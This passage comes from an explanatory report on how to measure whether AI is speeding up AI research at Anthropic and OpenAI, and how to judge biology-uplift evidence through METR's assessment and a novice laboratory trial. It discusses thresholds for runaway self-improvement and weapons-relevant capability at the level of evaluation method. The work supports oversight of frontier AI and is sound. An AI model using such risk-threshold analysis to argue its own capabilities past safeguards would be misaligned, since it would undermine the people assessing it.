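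The calculation also assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as before. The coding studies described earlier give reason to doubt this, since AI tends to write longer code and people check less of it. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

Researchers' productivity can rise more than the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Suppose the pace is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power. If computing power stays the same, making staff four times as productive doubles the pace, and making them 12 times as productive raises it to about 3.5 times its original level. A survey could therefore be right that staff are four times as productive, while progress has only just reached the doubled pace that Anthropic set as its threshold.

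### Counting the work that AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which measures the company's AI research and development work directly. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise it. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings.

Those ratings need checking against human ratings, because Claude may overestimate its own part in a project. People could classify a random sample of the same work without seeing Claude's ratings. Using the August rater to rate the February work again would show whether any of the increase came from a change in the rater.

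Even perfect ratings would not show that research had sped up. Suppose people do 100 units of work and Claude adds 35 units of minor experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. Claude then leads 26% of the total, although the people are working as before and may have learned little from the extra experiments. AI could also double everyone's speed as an assistant without leading any of the work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation data to Claude leading the company's internal research by mid-2027. That would be a forecast about how Anthropic divides its work, and the effect on progress could be larger or smaller.

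The same month, OpenAI stated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have.

Much of the evidence concerns how heavily OpenAI's staff use agents. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and agents across the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This ratio counts an agent that spends eight hours repeating a mistake as a full workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly describes the ratio as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, which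 is different from the number of researchers they could replace.

OpenAI also measured whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent had completed it. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

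The success rates may be misleading, because OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If failures are harder to recognise than successes, the rates will overstate how often the agents succeed. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so success rates could rise because researchers have learned which tasks to keep for themselves. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more complex tasks over time, which counts against that explanation.

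In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, technology writer Ramez Naam was less impressed by OpenAI's evidence and judged performance on its real research tasks to be flat. That would contradict OpenAI's success rates only if the tasks are comparable. A fixed set of tasks would be better for measuring a change in ability, but the tasks researchers actually delegate are closer to the criterion.

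High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. That fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities. But the volume of text is a poor measure of planning, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence and matter more than a thousand lines of code. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of code is easy to count but hard to interpret, and that measures closer to research progress are hard to develop and validate.

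### Whether progress at Anthropic has doubled

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct check on Anthropic's threshold. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and examined data on training, computing power, headcount and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

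The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table compares METR's estimates with two from Anthropic. Some of METR's figures come from the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Evidence | What it estimates | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | Growth in AECI since October 2025, relative to before | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5–2.8x) |
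| The same, with other choices of analysis | The same | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers | The same | 1.4x |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest internal models | Acceleration at Anthropic | 1.7x |
| Slack polls of Anthropic staff | Gain in individual productivity | About 12x |

The estimate of 1.9x is close to the 2x threshold, but its interval extends well above and below it. METR considered the Slack polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

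Unreleased models made a large difference. Zvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Naam published his essay before METR reported on the internal models, so his scepticism was more reasonable in September than it would be now. Outsiders can therefore misjudge the pace of research even when they interpret all the public scores correctly.

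A more basic limitation of the index as a criterion is that it estimates overall progress in capabilities, which Anthropic's threshold concerns, from benchmark scores. METR accepts that benchmark tasks are easy to verify and so may overstate the real improvement. If AI is particularly good at helping researchers raise benchmark scores, the index will rise faster than the abilities it is supposed to represent, and METR's finding will partly reflect progress at passing tests.

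Anthropic's judgment changed within weeks. On 22 September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that Anthropic's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI. On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 judged, with uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. The next day, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), who quotes both documents in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true because the system card concerns one model and the investor filing concerns the future.

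A document about a single model is poorly suited to assessing a company's pace of research, which depends on all the models its staff use, including those it never releases. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic was months late in recognising it.

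Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions and defended the redactions. He argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment, and METR reports that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

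### What would show that AI was the cause

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7x. This could fall short of the standard used in Anthropic's system card, which was a doubling attributable to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, reads the policy as requiring only that overall progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause. On that reading, she thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the policy's wording, which more data would not resolve.

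The earlier rate of progress is uncertain too. METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the appropriate baseline were 20% higher, the estimate of 1.9x would fall to about 1.6x.

Several other causes could have raised the pace. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique can speed up progress whether people or AI invented it. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, new data or a breakthrough might have started the acceleration but cannot account for how long it has lasted.

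Sceptics of METR's finding have favoured computing power as the explanation. Anthropic's computing power was already growing before October 2025, so only faster growth could explain a change of pace. METR is confident that growth in training compute did not speed up. But developers also use computing power for experiments, and METR's public statement doesn't settle whether the amount used for experiments grew faster. OpenAI has the same difficulty with its own figures. Its researchers ran more experiments as they used coding agents more, but they also had more computing power.

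Establishing the cause would require comparing research done with AI to similar research done without it. Ideally, a company would randomly assign half its projects to go without AI for several months, give each project the same computing power, and measure how much each improved the next model. If AI doubles the pace of research, the company would lose about a quarter of its progress during the experiment. Few companies would accept that loss while competing with one another.

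The experiment's result might still be hard to interpret. Projects without AI would use software that AI had helped write for other projects, so the experiment would understate AI's effect. Staff might refuse to take part, as many developers did in METR's second productivity trial. A few successful ideas may account for most of a model's improvement, so chance could decide which group did better.

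A more practical design would be for the company to give each new internal model to randomly chosen teams a month before the rest and compare their progress. The other teams would still have the old model, so nobody would have to work without AI. Repeating this with several models would show whether the ones with higher test scores speed up research more, which is what criterion validity requires. However, a month may be too short to see the full benefit.

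Progress becomes self-sustaining only if each gain in AI capability speeds up research enough to produce the next gain. Cunningham and colleagues (2026), discussed earlier with TasteVal, estimated an effect only about 58% of the size required, leaving out research taste. On that estimate, a company could double its pace of progress without setting off runaway growth. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year requires the acceleration to compound. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent faster progress over the next twelve months, but it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

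### A biology test and a laboratory trial

In biology, the ultimate criterion for a capability evaluation is real harm, which nobody would deliberately cause to validate a test. Developers therefore have to rely on substitutes, including written tests and trials with harmless laboratory work. Anthropic distinguishes CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known chemical or biological weapons, from CB-2 capabilities, which relate to novel ones. It treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having only CB-1 capabilities.

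AI has done very well on written tests of expert knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) consists of questions about how to solve practical problems in the laboratory. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions matched to their specialities, with internet access. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%, better than 94% of the experts. This could be taken to mean that anyone with access to such a model can get expert help with laboratory problems.

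Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether mid-2025 AI models helped people in an actual laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The main outcome was whether a person completed a whole sequence of laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

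The trial therefore found no benefit on its main outcome, but it could easily have missed one. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better, and a 6-point gain would nearly double the completion rate. If AI had doubled the rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. To have an 80% chance, it would have needed about 320 people in each group.

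Completion was rare because it required success at several stages. If a project has three stages and a novice has a 40% chance of passing each, the chance of passing all three is 6.4%. If AI raised the chance at each stage to 48%, completion would rise to about 11%. A modest benefit at each stage would produce a proportionally larger increase in completion, but with so few people finishing, the trial would probably not detect it. Counting success at each stage uses more of the data.

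The researchers also pooled the individual tasks in a post hoc analysis, which they chose after running the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from about 0.7 to 2.6. Because the interval includes 1, the result is compatible with no effect. The estimate is useful for planning another trial, but it is too uncertain to show whether AI helps novices.

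The written test provides complete questions that already contain the relevant details. In a laboratory, a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, recognise a useful answer and carry it out by hand, and the test includes none of these steps. Coding benchmarks differed from METR's first productivity trial in a similar way.

The contrast does not show that the written test lacks criterion validity, because one generation of models and one imprecise estimate of uplift cannot establish whether models with higher scores provide greater uplift. Testing this would require giving models with different scores to different groups of people. At 320 people per group, comparing three models with a control group would take 1,280 participants, more than eight times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

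The trial is also out of date as evidence about current AI. It used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may be better at guiding a beginner through a task or interpreting a photograph of a failed experiment. The 5.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a novice could do now, though the models' age isn't enough to estimate how much better the result would be.

Novices represent only some of the people developers worry about. A trained biologist may know which questions to ask and have the manual skills to use the answers, and so gain more from AI than a novice does. An expert might instead gain less, because they already know most of what the model can offer. A group can divide the work and keep trying for longer than a trial lasts. But trial participants have a working laboratory, which a malicious novice would first have to set up. Anthropic's judgment on CB-2 depends on whether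 a model can substitute for scarce expertise, so trials with experts would be more relevant to that threshold.

### Acting before the outcome is known

A scientist who cannot tell whether AI helps novices can wait for a larger trial. A developer who waits for proof that its model helps people make weapons may get that proof from an attack. The decision therefore depends on the costs of both mistakes as well as the strength of the evidence. In its simplest form, a precaution is worthwhile if

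probability of the danger × harm the precaution would prevent > cost of the precaution

A precaution that costs $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm is worth taking if the probability of that harm is above 1%. An uncertain result like the 1.4x in biology could therefore justify action even though it would not convince a scientist that the effect exists.

Developers already act before confirming that a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a weapons threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic's research threshold also includes expected progress, because security improvements take months and may come too late if the company waits for a full year of faster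 progress.

False alarms also do harm. Suppose one biology conversation in 100,000 is malicious, and an automatic filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch nine malicious ones and interrupt about 10,000 innocent ones. Most of the people affected would be students and scientists, and some of their work might have improved defences against disease. Anthropic has acknowledged a similar problem in cyber security, where it accepted a wider safety margin for Opus 5.5 while it worked to reduce false positives.

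Precautions in AI research can mean losing computing time or a commercial lead. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, it gave Astra-class models 59.2% less computing power in the work it analysed, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of that decline. The restriction therefore reduced OpenAI's research less than the 59.2% drop suggests, and may also have slowed its overall progress less than an outsider would expect.

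In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule, so they cannot confirm the delay. It accepts that Anthropic changed something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but notes that the company alone decides when it has done enough to resume.

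A successful precaution also makes it harder to learn whether the warning was right. If safeguards prevent an attack, the record looks the same as if nobody could have carried one out. If a company predicts that its pace of research will double and slows down in response, the measured pace may never reach 2x. The OSS psychologists had a similar problem because they never learned how the candidates they rejected would have performed.

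Developers can preserve some of the evidence by writing down their forecasts before they act. Anthropic could state how fast it expects its next models to improve with and without the delay, and METR could hold the confidential details until the results are in. It would still be uncertain what would have happened otherwise, but the company could not change its prediction after seeing the outcome.
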